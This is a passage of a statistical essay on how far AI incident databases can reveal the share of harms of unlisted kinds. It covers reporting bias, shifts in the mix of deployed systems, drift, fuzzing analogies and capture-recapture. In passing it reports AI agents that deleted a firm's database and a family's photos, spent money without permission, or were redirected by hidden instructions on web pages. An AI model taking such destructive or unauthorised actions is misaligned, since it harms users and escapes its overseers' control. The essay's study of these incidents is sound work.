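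The limits of 0.1 and 10 are also only an assumption, and the database cannot confirm it because some kinds of harm may never be entered. Suppose these unreported kinds make up half of all incidents, the other kinds all have the same reporting probability, and the reported unseen share is 2%. The true share is then 51%. If the unreported kinds make up 90% of incidents, the true share is 90.2%. The database looks the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to put an upper limit on the true share.

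*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) proposes another way to express this uncertainty, using bounds from the economist Charles Manski that widen with the fraction of incidents that go unreported. The proposal concerns trends in harm, but the same reasoning works for the unseen share. If a fraction u of all incidents go unreported, the true share is lowest when all of those belong to listed kinds, and highest when none do:

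(1 − u)V ≤ U ≤ (1 − u)V + u.

With V at 1.7% and half of all incidents unreported, U could be anywhere from 0.85% to 51%. With 90% unreported, the upper bound is 90%. These bounds hold for any value of R, but they are informative only if most incidents reach the database.

### Why listed kinds tend to have higher reporting probabilities

A kind joins the list only after somebody reports an incident of that kind. This alone tends to push R above 1.

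In a simple example with a large number of equally common kinds, half are well reported, with a reporting probability of 10%, and half are poorly reported, with a probability of 1%. When the well-reported kinds have an average of two entries each, the poorly reported kinds have an average of 0.2. About 14% of the well-reported kinds and 82% of the poorly reported kinds are still unlisted. The average reporting probability is then 8.4% for listed kinds and 2.3% for unlisted kinds, so R is 3.7.

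The imbalance grows as the database grows. By the time the well-reported kinds average five entries each, R has risen to 6.8, and the true unseen share is five times the reported share, up from 2.4 times at the earlier point. A longer record can therefore give a narrower interval around a figure that is proportionally further from the truth.

Real kinds of harm are not equally common, and the rarest may be the most newsworthy. If rare kinds have high reporting probabilities, R could still be below 1.

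### The six stages of reporting

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass to appear in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. They argue that biases multiply from one stage to the next, so modest differences at each stage can produce a large difference overall. If incidents of one kind have a 90% chance of passing each stage, 53% of them enter the database. If incidents of another kind have a 61% chance at each stage, only 5% do, so the reporting rates differ by a factor of about ten.

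*Detection* is harder for dependence on a chatbot, which may develop over months, than for a crash, which is obvious immediately. Jiao and colleagues warn that dependence, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. If such harms are missing from the list, the reported unseen share is too low.

*Attribution* means recognising that an AI system was involved. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. No applicant has the money to bring a claim, no journalist investigates, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone naming the pattern. Harms that people already understand are easier to attribute, and Li and colleagues suggest that databases may over-represent deepfake impersonation for this reason. Richards,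 Benn and Zilka (2025), who studied 962 AIID incidents in *From Incidents to Insights*, expect the database to leave out harms that nobody has yet described well. Harms without a name are unlikely to be on anyone's list, so this stage also makes the reported share too low.

Recording can bias the reported unseen share in either direction. Li and colleagues note that people may hide their unauthorised use of generative AI at work or university. Cheating is already on their list of harms, so hiding it reduces the number of entries for listed harms and makes the share too high. Near harms also leave few records. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI agents, notes that people seldom report safeguards that worked.

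*Disclosure* depends on the motives of whoever holds the record. McGregor told the US government workshop that accident data can improve products but also bears on product liability, which makes sharing it politically difficult. Children depend on others to report what happened to them. In all 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, a third party such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator gave the account.

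Disclosure is incomplete even in aviation, which has international rules for investigating accidents. According to *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which combines accident records from several countries, only 57% of 269 commercial accidents between 2018 and 2023 had a published final report. In interviews, pilots in Greece said that fear of blame and career damage discourages them from reporting incidents.

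News coverage can have the opposite effect. Richards and colleagues point out that journalists favour surprising or controversial cases. A harm that has never happened before is more surprising than the fiftieth voice-cloning fraud, so this preference makes the reported unseen share too high.

*Capture* happens when somebody adds a published report to the database. Richards and colleagues say that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media are captured, almost all of them from reports in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and company filings, also warns that databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. A harm specific to one country or language may therefore go unlisted for years. But editors who merge repeats into earlier entries lower the reporting probability of kinds that are already listed. In the earlier example, where editors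 merged 800 of 1,000 incidents into existing entries, R was about 0.19.

*Scope* is whether the report fits the database's definition of an incident. Li and colleagues found that both of their sources define an incident as a single event, and one of them requires it to be sudden. Harms such as declining critical thinking or climate damage might take years to measure and would not qualify. The reporting probability of such harms may be zero, in which case no upper limit is possible.

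Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent dramatic, novel harms that clearly involve AI and affect people with the means to complain in English. They expect slow, diffuse harms to be largely missing. A list can be missing harms of both types, and the direction of the total error depends on how common each type is.

For example, suppose the reporting probability is 5% for listed kinds, 20% for dramatic unlisted kinds and 0.2% for slow unlisted kinds.

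| Dramatic unlisted kinds, share of all incidents | Slow unlisted kinds, share of all incidents | True unseen share | Reported unseen share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 9% | 10% | 4.6% |

The reported share is twice the true share in the first row and less than half of it in the second. An analyst with a few hundred entries could not tell 4.0% from 4.6%, so would not know whether to adjust the figure up or down.

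### How much reporting probabilities vary in medicine

Reporting probabilities can't be estimated from a database of AI incidents alone, because the estimate requires a separate count of what happened. Such counts are sometimes available in medicine. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review of how hospitals handle harmful reactions to drugs, cites a finding that as many as 94% of reactions go unreported. Underreporting matters here only if its rate differs between kinds of reaction, and the rates differ widely.

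In a Canadian study in the review, only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, appeared in the national monitoring programme. In Australia, staff at one centre reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients, and another group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis had a reporting rate of 47.5%. The highest of these rates is about 18 times the lowest. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is itself a severe skin reaction, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the countries and their reporting systems rather than from the type of harm.

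Reporting rates for the same harm can also differ by product. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, a study of health records from Valencia, Spain, found that only about 28% of cases of this nerve disorder after vaccination had reached the regional monitoring centre. It cites earlier work in which reporting rates ranged from 12% to 64% across vaccines. A US study described in *Vaccine Safety Forum* (1997) also found that severe reactions were reported more completely than mild ones.

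R compares averages over many kinds, so it should vary less than the rates for individual kinds. But the medical examples are serious conditions that doctors had diagnosed and could report through an official system. Many AI harms have no equivalent diagnosis or reporting system, so limits of 0.1 and 10 do not seem too cautious.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues found two AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 that described American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They estimated from other data that this happened in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

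They based the estimates on OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied this rate to American users of any chatbot, whose number they estimated at 34 million a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. They then multiplied the result by the share of undesirable responses, which they inferred from OpenAI's tests to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

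The ratio of 12 AIID entries to 4 million conversations, three in a million, is not a reporting probability because the units differ. Most of the conversations probably did not lead to physical harm. Both AIID entries for 2024 are deaths, but only six of the 12 for 2025 are individual cases. To calculate a reporting probability for deaths, an analyst would need the number of deaths that followed such conversations, which Mengesha and colleagues do not estimate.

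The comparison shows how much the reporting probability depends on the definition of a kind. The probability may be fairly high for "suicide after encouragement from a chatbot", because some families sue and newspapers cover the lawsuits, but almost every incident of "chatbot fails to discourage self-harm" goes unrecorded. A kind with millions of incidents a year could also largely determine the true unseen share by itself. Adding that kind to the list would make the share much lower but would barely change the database.

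### Driverless cars in California

Companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, even if the press doesn't cover it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen et al., 2026) compares these reports with the AIID's driverless-car incidents from January 2019 to February 2025.

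The AIID had at most four incidents a month, and none in 54% of months. The state received between one and 22 collision reports every month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was weak, at 0.12. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also used each series to assign every month to one of six phases, from no evidence of a harm, through rapid growth, to a rare harm under control. The two series gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Changes in the state's figures in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 did not appear in the AIID.

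These figures do not give a reporting probability either. The state's reports include minor collisions that few newspapers would cover, while the AIID includes incidents without a collision and some from outside California. The figures also cover only one type of AI system, so they cannot show whether the AIID includes driverless-car collisions more or less often than harms outside the list. But driverless cars attract a lot of press attention and have identifiable operators, so if the AIID follows the official count this poorly for them, there is little reason to expect it to do better for harms that are harder to see.

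### How few people choose the entries

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined who had submitted the 657 incidents that were in the AIID in May 2024. Seven submitters, counting "Anonymous" as one, accounted for 70% of the incidents. Four named people submitted about half. The most active, Atherton, submitted 149, or 23%.

The concentration has since increased. In June 2026 eDiscovery Today, a legal technology blog, found 825 submissions under Atherton's name on the AI Incident Database's leaderboard of submitters. "Anonymous" came next with 157. The database held about 1,500 incidents at the time, so if each submission corresponds to one incident, Atherton had supplied more than half of them.

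This partly reflects how much work the editors do. Richards and colleagues found that most other people who submit a report do so only once, and the AIID would be much smaller without its editors. But relying on a few people makes R depend heavily on what they read and decide to look for. As a possible example, Richards and colleagues note that seven incidents in their sample involve ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and that a small team of editors had submitted many of the reports about government uses of AI such as this one.

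An editor's interests could raise or lower the reported unseen share. Looking for unfamiliar harms will turn up more of them and raise the share, while searching for known keywords will mostly turn up more incidents of kinds already listed and lower it. A new editor, or a month spent on one topic, could change R even if the harms themselves stayed the same.

### When one report leads to others

So far, R has been the only problem, and the interval has remained exact for the reported unseen share. If one report makes similar reports more likely, the interval is no longer exact even for that share, because the entries are not independent draws.

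Drug safety researchers call an increase in reports of a newly identified reaction a *notoriety effect*. When attention to one drug increases reports about similar drugs, they call it a *spillover effect* (*Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*). Litigation and media attention can also prompt reports, according to *Post-marketing safety profile of meningococcal group B vaccines*. In the Valencia study, reporting rates were higher for a type of COVID-19 vaccine that had already caused public alarm over blood clots.

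Aviation shows a similar pattern. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a study of US commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary reports, even after accounting for earlier reports. A lawsuit over one chatbot-related suicide could likewise lead other families to recognise what had happened to them and journalists to look for more cases. The resulting reports would describe real cases but reach the database close together.

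Bursts of entries of the same kind make the interval too narrow. Suppose entries always arrive in groups of three of the same kind, and the analyst stops at the seventh entry outside the list. That entry is the first of the third group, so the result depends on three independent events instead of seven. When the unseen share is small, the 95% interval then contains the reported share only about 73% of the time. If entries arrive in pairs, the figure is about 83%. In both cases, most of the intervals that miss the reported share lie entirely below it.

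The worked example may contain such a burst, since three of its seven unlisted incidents involved AI agents that spent money without permission. An analyst cannot tell from the count whether the three were independent or whether coverage of the first led to reports of the other two.

### Whether stable biases cancel out

Mengesha and colleagues argue that a constant reporting bias cancels out when an analyst compares periods, provided the method of measurement does not change. A database that always records 1% of the cases of a certain harm will still show whether that harm has doubled.

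The odds formula supports this up to a point. With the same kind list in both periods,

true odds in period 2 / true odds in period 1 = (reported odds in period 2 / reported odds in period 1) × (R in period 2 / R in period 1).

If R has not changed, the last factor is 1, so a rise in the reported unseen share from 1% to 2% means the true odds have roughly doubled, whatever the value of R. This could help a safety team check whether its list is going out of date, but not an insurer setting a price, because the true share might have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 9% to 17%.

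It is also hard to check whether reporting is stable. In the self-harm example, the AIID's entries for individual cases rose from two in 2024 to six in 2025, while the estimated number of conversations rose by a factor of only 1.7. Such cases may have become more likely to reach the database, but with only eight cases, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time if reporting had not changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, predicts that growing public attention will increase reporting and growing familiarity with AI will reduce it, and suggests that the reduction is probably much larger.

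Mengesha and colleagues compare one harm with itself, so they need only that harm's reporting probability to stay the same. That is not enough for the unseen share, because R is an average over many kinds of harm, weighted by how common they are, and it can change even if every kind's reporting probability is constant. The two rows in the earlier table of dramatic and slow harms could describe the same list in successive years, with identical reporting probabilities but slow harms more common in the second year. The true unseen share rises from 2% to 10%, but the reported share rises only from 4.0% to 4.6%.

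## What a changing mix of AI systems does to the interval

Even if every incident enters the database, so that the reported and true unseen shares are equal, the interval can still fail because the urn model also requires fixed proportions of harm types. Different AI systems cause different harms, so these proportions change whenever people adopt new systems or use old ones more or less.

Let w(d) be the share of incidents that come from deployment type d, such as robotaxis or image generators, and U(d) the unseen share among those incidents alone. The overall unseen share is then a weighted average:

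U = Σ w(d) × U(d), summed over every type of deployment.

The *deployment mix* is the share of incidents that each group of systems causes, and these shares are the weights. Suppose that 1% of incidents from established systems fall outside the kind list, compared with 10% of incidents from new systems. If new systems cause a tenth of all incidents, the unseen share is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If they cause two fifths, the unseen share rises to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10% = 4.6%.

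The interval from the earlier example, 0.7% to 3.5%, contains an unseen share of 1.9% but not one of 4.6%. It stops containing the unseen share once new systems cause more than about 28% of incidents. More generally, if an analyst computes a 95% interval while the share is 1.9% and the share then jumps to 4.6%, the interval contains the new value only about 26% of the time.

Neither type of system has to become more dangerous for this to happen. Each weight depends on *exposure*, the amount of use in which a harm could occur, multiplied by the number of incidents per unit of use. If incident rates stay the same and the use of new systems grows sixfold relative to that of established systems, new systems' share of incidents rises from a tenth to two fifths. If new systems' incident rate halves, the same rise requires twelvefold relative growth in use.

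### New proportions and new possibilities

In this example, both types of system existed from the start and only their weights changed. New kinds of harm can also become possible when a new type of system arrives or an old one gains an ability. An AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating software tools, can delete a company's database only after somebody gives it access. Atherton's roundup for February to April 2026 lists a coding agent that reportedly deleted the database of a firm called PocketOS, and another agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop.

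The total change in the unseen share is the sum of two parts:

change in U = Σ (new w − old w) × old U(d) + Σ new w × (new U(d) − old U(d)).

The first part comes from the mix and equals 2.7 percentage points in the example. The second comes from changes within each type. If new abilities raised the unseen share of new systems from 10% to 15%, this would add 0.4 × 5 = 2 percentage points and bring the total unseen share to 6.6%.

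Past incidents give some evidence about the first part, because new systems caused one in ten of them, but no number of past incidents can provide evidence about harms that were impossible at the time.

A broad list can hide such a harm, for example by counting a deleted database as one more case of property damage.

The unseen share can also fall when the mix changes. If voice-cloning fraud, a listed kind, doubles and nothing else changes, the next incident is less likely to be of an unlisted kind because listed kinds make up more of the total, even though new kinds still appear as often per month as before.

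### How the mix has moved

Malicious actors account for 35% of the AIID incidents that the MIT AI Risk Repository classified in an earlier overview, and for 57% of those from 2025. The 35% includes 2025, so the share in earlier years must have been lower. In MIT's breakdown by year, the share of incidents involving fraud and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents.

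Abraham and colleagues looked for the date of the change in 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. The monthly counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged in 2023. They adjusted the counts for web searches for "deepfake" and for the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted series jumps in March 2022, about a year before the surge, and stays high for the remaining 43 months. This result held when they varied the model's settings. However, a tool's popularity among programmers is a crude measure of how many people use it.

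Driverless cars show how growing exposure can hide a change in the incident rate. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of AIID incidents per month was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles driven in California appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. The mix of systems can also change abruptly when companies enter or leave a market. Abraham and colleagues identify three such changes in California from AIID reports: Waymo's earliest incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023.

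The most striking recent change is in cyberattacks. *AI Hacking Incidents*, a public tracker, lists 289 reported attacks since 2023 in which the attackers used AI or probably did. In all 27 cases from 2024, AI only assisted human attackers. It carried out at least part of the attack itself in 13 of 80 cases in 2025 (16%) and in 79 of 177 cases in 2026 up to 17 November (45%). This shift is about as large as the one in the invented example, but it covers only one area of harm.

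The tracker counts only published reports, and security firms may be looking harder for AI than they used to. But this would explain the whole increase only if firms had become much more likely to publish autonomous attacks than other attacks.

### Real change or a change in the record

Agents are less prominent in the AIID. Atherton did not group them separately in the roundup for November 2025 to January 2026, although one of its 108 entries describes a spying campaign run with a coding agent and another describes an agent that lost money operating an office vending machine. In the next roundup, Atherton reported a "pronounced cluster of agentic AI incidents". The table compares that roundup with the one after it on four of Atherton's themes. The last column covers only incidents that happened between May and July, according to the dates in Atherton's list.

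| Theme | Added February to April 2026 (109) | Added May to July 2026 (148) | Added and happened May to July 2026 (56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 (20%) | 27 (18%) | 11 (20%) |
| Political influence | 16 (15%) | 25 (17%) | 12 (21%) |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 (6%) | 18 (12%) | 4 (7%) |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 12 (11%) | 11 (7%) | 7 (13%) |

Of the 148 entries, 88 describe events from before May, four have no date, and 56 describe events from the three-month period. Among those 56, agents and cybersecurity outnumber physical systems. By date of entry, the share of physical systems doubled and that of agents fell, but only four of the 18 incidents with physical systems are known to have happened in the period. Atherton explains that editors had been working through older reports. The counts by incident date are provisional, because later reports will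 add incidents from the same months. The fall from 12 agent and cybersecurity entries to 11 could also easily be due to chance, and Atherton notes that several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off.

Public databases may also miss most agent incidents. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), published in September, relays a report by the news site Axios that AI companies had found tens of thousands of agent incidents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Those without known harm would count as incidents here only if they nearly caused harm. But if there were 20,000 and 1% caused harm, those 200 would outnumber the 148 entries that the AIID added from May to July.

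The causes of agent incidents are hard to classify from news reports. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause can be the agent's tools, hidden instructions on a web page, or the code that connects the model to other software. An investigator may need the agent's activity logs and written reasoning to tell these causes apart, and voluntary databases usually have neither.

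Incident labels can also change. The MIT AI Risk Repository's earlier overview placed around 425 of about 1,200 incidents (35%) in the EU's high-risk class. A later version gives 26%. New incidents alone could produce this drop only if the archive had grown to more than 1,600 and almost none of the additions were high-risk. A change in the classifier is more likely, since its developers revise it after checking samples of its output.

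Total counts do not show whether harm is growing either. The OECD says AI incidents have been getting more media attention but have shrunk as a share of all AI news. There is good evidence of a real shift towards deepfakes and fraud. It has continued for years, and it still appears in the deepfake series after an adjustment for public attention. A shift towards agents is very likely, but no public source measures its size across all AI harms.

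### How far back 350 incidents reach

By 21 September 2026, the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1697. The latest 350 incident numbers go back to entries that editors added in January, so an interval based on those incidents covers about eight months of additions. When the database grew more slowly, 350 incidents covered a longer period. Atherton counted 101 new entries from August to October 2025, and at that rate 350 would have taken more than ten months.

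If the mix keeps changing during those months, the interval reflects an average of past mixes. Suppose new systems grow steadily from 10% to 40% of incidents over 350 entries and keep growing at that rate. An analyst who starts counting when this growth begins, with r = 7, stops after about 250 entries on average. The 95% interval then contains the unseen share for the next incident only about 80% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

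A shorter window reduces this lag but requires a smaller r, which makes the interval wider. The table uses the constants from Lladser and colleagues, with an unseen share of 2% and 40 new entries a month, about the AIID's average from November 2025 to July 2026.

| r | Upper end ÷ lower end | Average number of incidents | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 100 | 2.5 months |
| 4 | 10 | 200 | 5 months |
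| 7 | 5 | 350 | 9 months |
| 14 | 3 | 700 | 17.5 months |
| 94 | 1.5 | 4,700 | almost 10 years |

An insurer that wants to know the share to within a factor of 1.5 would have to average over a decade in which most of today's systems did not exist. A ten-week window gives the mix of systems less time to change, but the upper end of the interval is then 24 times the lower end.

The exact method still adapts faster than the Good–Turing estimate, because it uses only incidents that arrive after the analyst fixes the list. Suppose a database holds 1,250 incidents from an old mix of systems and 350 from a new one. Twelve harm types from the old period and ten from the new one appear exactly once in the whole record, so the Good–Turing estimate is 22/1,600, or 1.4%. Ten of the latest 350 incidents (2.9%) are of a type found nowhere else in the record, so pooling the two periods roughly halves the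 estimate for the current mix.

An analyst using the exact method could fix the list when the mix changes and count only incidents after that date. If 4.6% of later incidents fell outside the list, the seventh of these would arrive after about 150 incidents on average. The method takes longer to detect an improvement, because new kinds appear less often. At 1.9%, the average wait is about 370 incidents.

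### Late reports

The order of entries is also a poor guide to the order of events. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days between an incident and its reports. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. These figures are not directly comparable, since a few very late reports can raise a mean a great deal, but the difference is still large. At 40 entries a month, about 220 entries are added in 170 days.

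A window of recent entries therefore combines this month's deepfakes with driverless-car incidents from last winter. The reporting delay matters most for a type of system that is growing quickly. If its incidents doubled every 170 days and each took exactly 170 days to reach the database, the database would show them at half their current rate. If that system also caused many unlisted harms, the interval would be too low.

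Sorting by event date does not solve the problem, because the latest months would contain mostly harms that people report quickly, and the mix in those months would change as slower reports came in.

### What shuffling hides

Lladser and colleagues could reasonably shuffle their microbe data because they wanted to know what was in one sample, and the order of the data didn't matter for that. Shuffling AI incidents removes their order, which is the only evidence of drift.

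In a hypothetical record of 700 incidents, 20 kinds appear once and all the others appear in both halves. In the real order, four of the 20 are in the first half and 16 in the second. If the analyst freezes the list of kinds halfway, 16 of the later 350 incidents, or 4.6%, fall outside it. After shuffling, each of the 20 is equally likely to land in either half, so an average of ten incidents, or 2.9%, fall outside the list. An interval computed from the shuffled record would probably contain 2.9% and appear to work.

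The same shuffling can reveal drift if the analyst compares its results with the real order. Under the urn model, every order of the same incidents is equally likely, so the real one should look like a typical shuffle. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a measure in advance, such as the number of once-only kinds in the second half, and calculate it for the real order.
2. Shuffle the record 10,000 times and calculate the same measure each time.
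3. Count how often a shuffle gives a result at least as extreme as the real one.

In the example, only about 0.6% of shuffles put 16 or more of the 20 kinds in the second half, which is strong evidence against the urn model. Without the shuffles, counting the first appearances of all kinds would not be a fair test, because the early part of any record contains more first appearances than the later part.

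A small record can easily pass this test despite considerable drift. If a record had 20 once-only kinds, each twice as likely to fall in the second half as in the first, a test with a 5% threshold would detect the drift only about 30% of the time.

A test can also fail for reasons other than drift. In Atherton's list for May to July 2026, 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, and 12 of those have consecutive numbers. The chance of a run that long in a random order is less than one in a trillion. But the run comes from Atherton's search of the Kosovan press, so it is not evidence of a trend in AI harm. An analyst can shuffle whole weeks instead of single incidents, which keeps such bursts together so that the test mainly detects slower changes. This requires many weeks of data, and the analyst still cannot tell a change in harms from a change in what editors look for.

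### The same problem in software testing

Software engineers have studied a similar problem. A *fuzzer* runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find bugs. Each input is a draw, and each part of the code it reaches is a colour. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme used the Good–Turing estimate to decide when to stop testing. If no bug has appeared, the *residual risk*, which is the chance that the next input reveals one, is at most the chance that the input reaches new code. In one example, the estimated chance of reaching new code fell from 7 in a million after 12 hours to 0.8 in a million after a day.

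This works for a fuzzer that always generates inputs in the same way. But many popular fuzzers, called greybox fuzzers, save any input that reaches new code and make variations of it, so each discovery changes the probabilities for later inputs. This effect is known as *adaptive bias*. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that it makes estimates designed for a fixed distribution substantially understate the risk. An engineer who trusted those estimates might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of safety.

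AI incident records have two similar sources of adaptive bias. Fraudsters keep what works, and Atherton describes scammers who adjust their deepfakes according to what attracts clicks. Editors also adapt when one report leads them to search for more like it. Neither group is mainly searching for new kinds, as a fuzzer is, so the bias could be in either direction. A fraudster who copies a successful scam adds an incident of a kind already listed, which lowers the unseen share.

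In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues dealt with the changing distribution by dividing a test run into overlapping windows. Within each window, they shuffled the inputs to remove the drift and estimated the rate at which the fuzzer was reaching new code. They then fitted a line to these estimates, with both time and rate on logarithmic scales, and extended it into the future. For four of the five programs they tested, the error was at least ten times smaller than with an older method that ignored the drift. An incident analyst faces the same choice of window length, since a longer window contains more data but also more drift. The analyst has far less data to work with, though, because the AIID gains one or two incidents a day, while a fuzzer can produce thousands of inputs a second.

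Good–Turing estimates can also be too high in fuzzing, because one input may reach hundreds of new pieces of code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the estimate reaches 10.21, although no probability can exceed 1. Counting the inputs that reach any code reached only once, instead of the pieces of code, lowers the estimate to 0.03. The method also reduced the error for greybox fuzzers by up to a factor of ten. But its proof assumes a fixed distribution, and Lee and Böhme note that earlier work on changing distributions also relied on fixed-distribution theory.

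## Data and corrections that could make the interval valid

A changing mix of AI systems is the easiest problem to correct, because much of the data already exists. Correcting for unequal reporting requires information from outside the database, some of which only AI companies or governments can supply.

### A separate interval for each type of system

An analyst can compute a separate interval for each deployment type and combine them according to today's mix. This restores the assumption of fixed proportions if only the number of incidents each deployment type causes has changed. It does not help when a deployment type itself changes, for example when AI agents gain access to payment systems.

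Take the earlier drift example, in which new systems grew from a tenth of incidents to two fifths. Suppose the analyst uses r = 7 for both types, and the seventh incident outside the kind list is the 700th from established systems and the 70th from new ones. The estimates are 6/700, or 0.86%, and 6/70, or 8.6%. With today's mix,

estimated unseen share = 0.6 × 0.86% + 0.4 × 8.6% = 3.9%.

The old mix would have given 1.6%.

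For a combined 95% interval, the analyst can compute a 97.5% interval for each type. With r = 7 and the 2.5% chance of missing the true value split equally between the two ends, the constants are 2.44 and 14.21. Both intervals then contain their true values at least 95% of the time. Weighting the two lower ends and the two upper ends by today's mix gives a combined interval of 1.6% to 9.3%.

The mix is easier to estimate than the unseen shares, because every recent incident counts towards it. If 40 of the latest 100 incidents come from new systems, the 95% interval for their share is about 30% to 50%. Across that range, the estimated unseen share varies only from 3.2% to 4.7%.

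Recent entries over-represent harms that people report quickly, so an analyst may prefer to calculate the mix of harm types from exposure data. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that such data exist for almost nothing except driverless cars, for which miles driven and vehicles in operation are available. Nobody keeps a register of deepfakes, and nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI affects, although almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants.

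In medicine, exposure could be measured in model outputs, clinical decisions that use those outputs, or patient visits. The choice can change the weights. If a hospital's software starts producing twice as many outputs per patient, a projection based on outputs doubles the hospital's expected incidents, while one based on visits leaves them unchanged.

Separate intervals also need more data. With ten types of system, each with an unseen share of 2%, reaching r = 7 for all of them takes at least 3,500 incidents on average, about twice as many as the AIID holds. A type of system with no recorded incidents could have any unseen share from 0% to 100%. If it now causes 5% of incidents, it adds five percentage points to the upper end of the interval.

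### Weighting by reporting probability

An analyst who knows each kind's reporting probability, s, can count each entry as 1/s incidents. For example, an entry counts as 50 incidents if its kind has a reporting probability of 2%. This method, *inverse-probability weighting*, restores the true proportions of every kind that has some chance of reaching the database.

The table applies it to 350 invented entries, seven of which are outside the kind list.

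| Later entries | Number | Reporting probability | Incidents they stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed kinds, often reported | 300 | 10% | 3,000 |
| Listed kinds, seldom reported | 43 | 2% | 2,150 |
| Unlisted kinds, often reported | 5 | 5% | 100 |
| Unlisted kinds, seldom reported | 2 | 0.5% | 400 |

Without weights, the estimated unseen share is 7/350, or 2%. With weights, it is 500/5,650, or 8.8%. But two entries supply 400 of the 500 unlisted incidents, so one fewer such entry would lower the estimate to 5.5%, and one more would raise it to 12%.

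The exact interval does not work with weights because it requires every entry to count once. The analyst can delete entries at random instead. Here the lowest reporting probability is 0.5%, so the analyst keeps every entry with that probability, one in four of those with 2%, one in ten of those with 5%, and one in 20 of those with 10%. Every incident of these kinds then has the same 0.5% chance of being in the reduced record, and the interval is exact again if the urn model's other conditions hold. Only about 28 of the 350 entries remain, and reaching r = 7 would take about 980 original entries on average.

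Neither version can recover kinds that nobody ever reports, because they have no entries to weight. The 8.8% leaves them out.

Reporting probabilities have to come from an independent count of incidents, which is possible in some fields. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff account for 7%.

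When 91% of collisions are reported, weights hardly matter. If 2% of the reported collisions were of unlisted kinds, the true share would be between 1.8% and 10.8%, whatever the missing 9% were like.

### Estimating what two databases both miss

Without an independent count, an analyst can compare two incomplete databases. Suppose database A holds 100 incidents of some kind, database B holds 80, and 40 are in both. A therefore contains half of B's incidents. If it also contains half of all incidents, there were 200:

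estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both = 100 × 80/40 = 200.

The two databases together hold 140 different incidents, and *capture–recapture* estimates that about 60 more are in neither. Biologists use this method to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It also gives the reporting probabilities needed for weighting, here 50% for database A and 40% for database B.

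The formula assumes that an incident's presence in one database does not affect its chance of being in the other. The AIID and the OECD monitor break this assumption because both rely on the news. Suppose 400 incidents happened and newspapers covered 200 of them. If A records half of the covered incidents and B independently records 40%, they hold 100 and 80, with 40 in common. These are the same counts as before, so the formula again gives 200. That is the number of incidents in the news, and the formula would give the same answer if 4,000 incidents had happened and newspapers had still covered only 200.

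Poor matching instead raises the estimate, to 267 if the analyst fails to recognise ten of the 40 shared incidents. The OECD monitor's duplicates make such mistakes likely, so the analyst should merge them before matching.

The self-harm cases show how little two news-based sources can add. For 2025, Mengesha and colleagues found six individual American cases in the AIID and three in the OECD monitor. If all three were also in the AIID, the formula would give a total of six, with none missing, but if only one was, it would give 18. Neither total would account for the estimated 4 million conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, since very few of those could become news.

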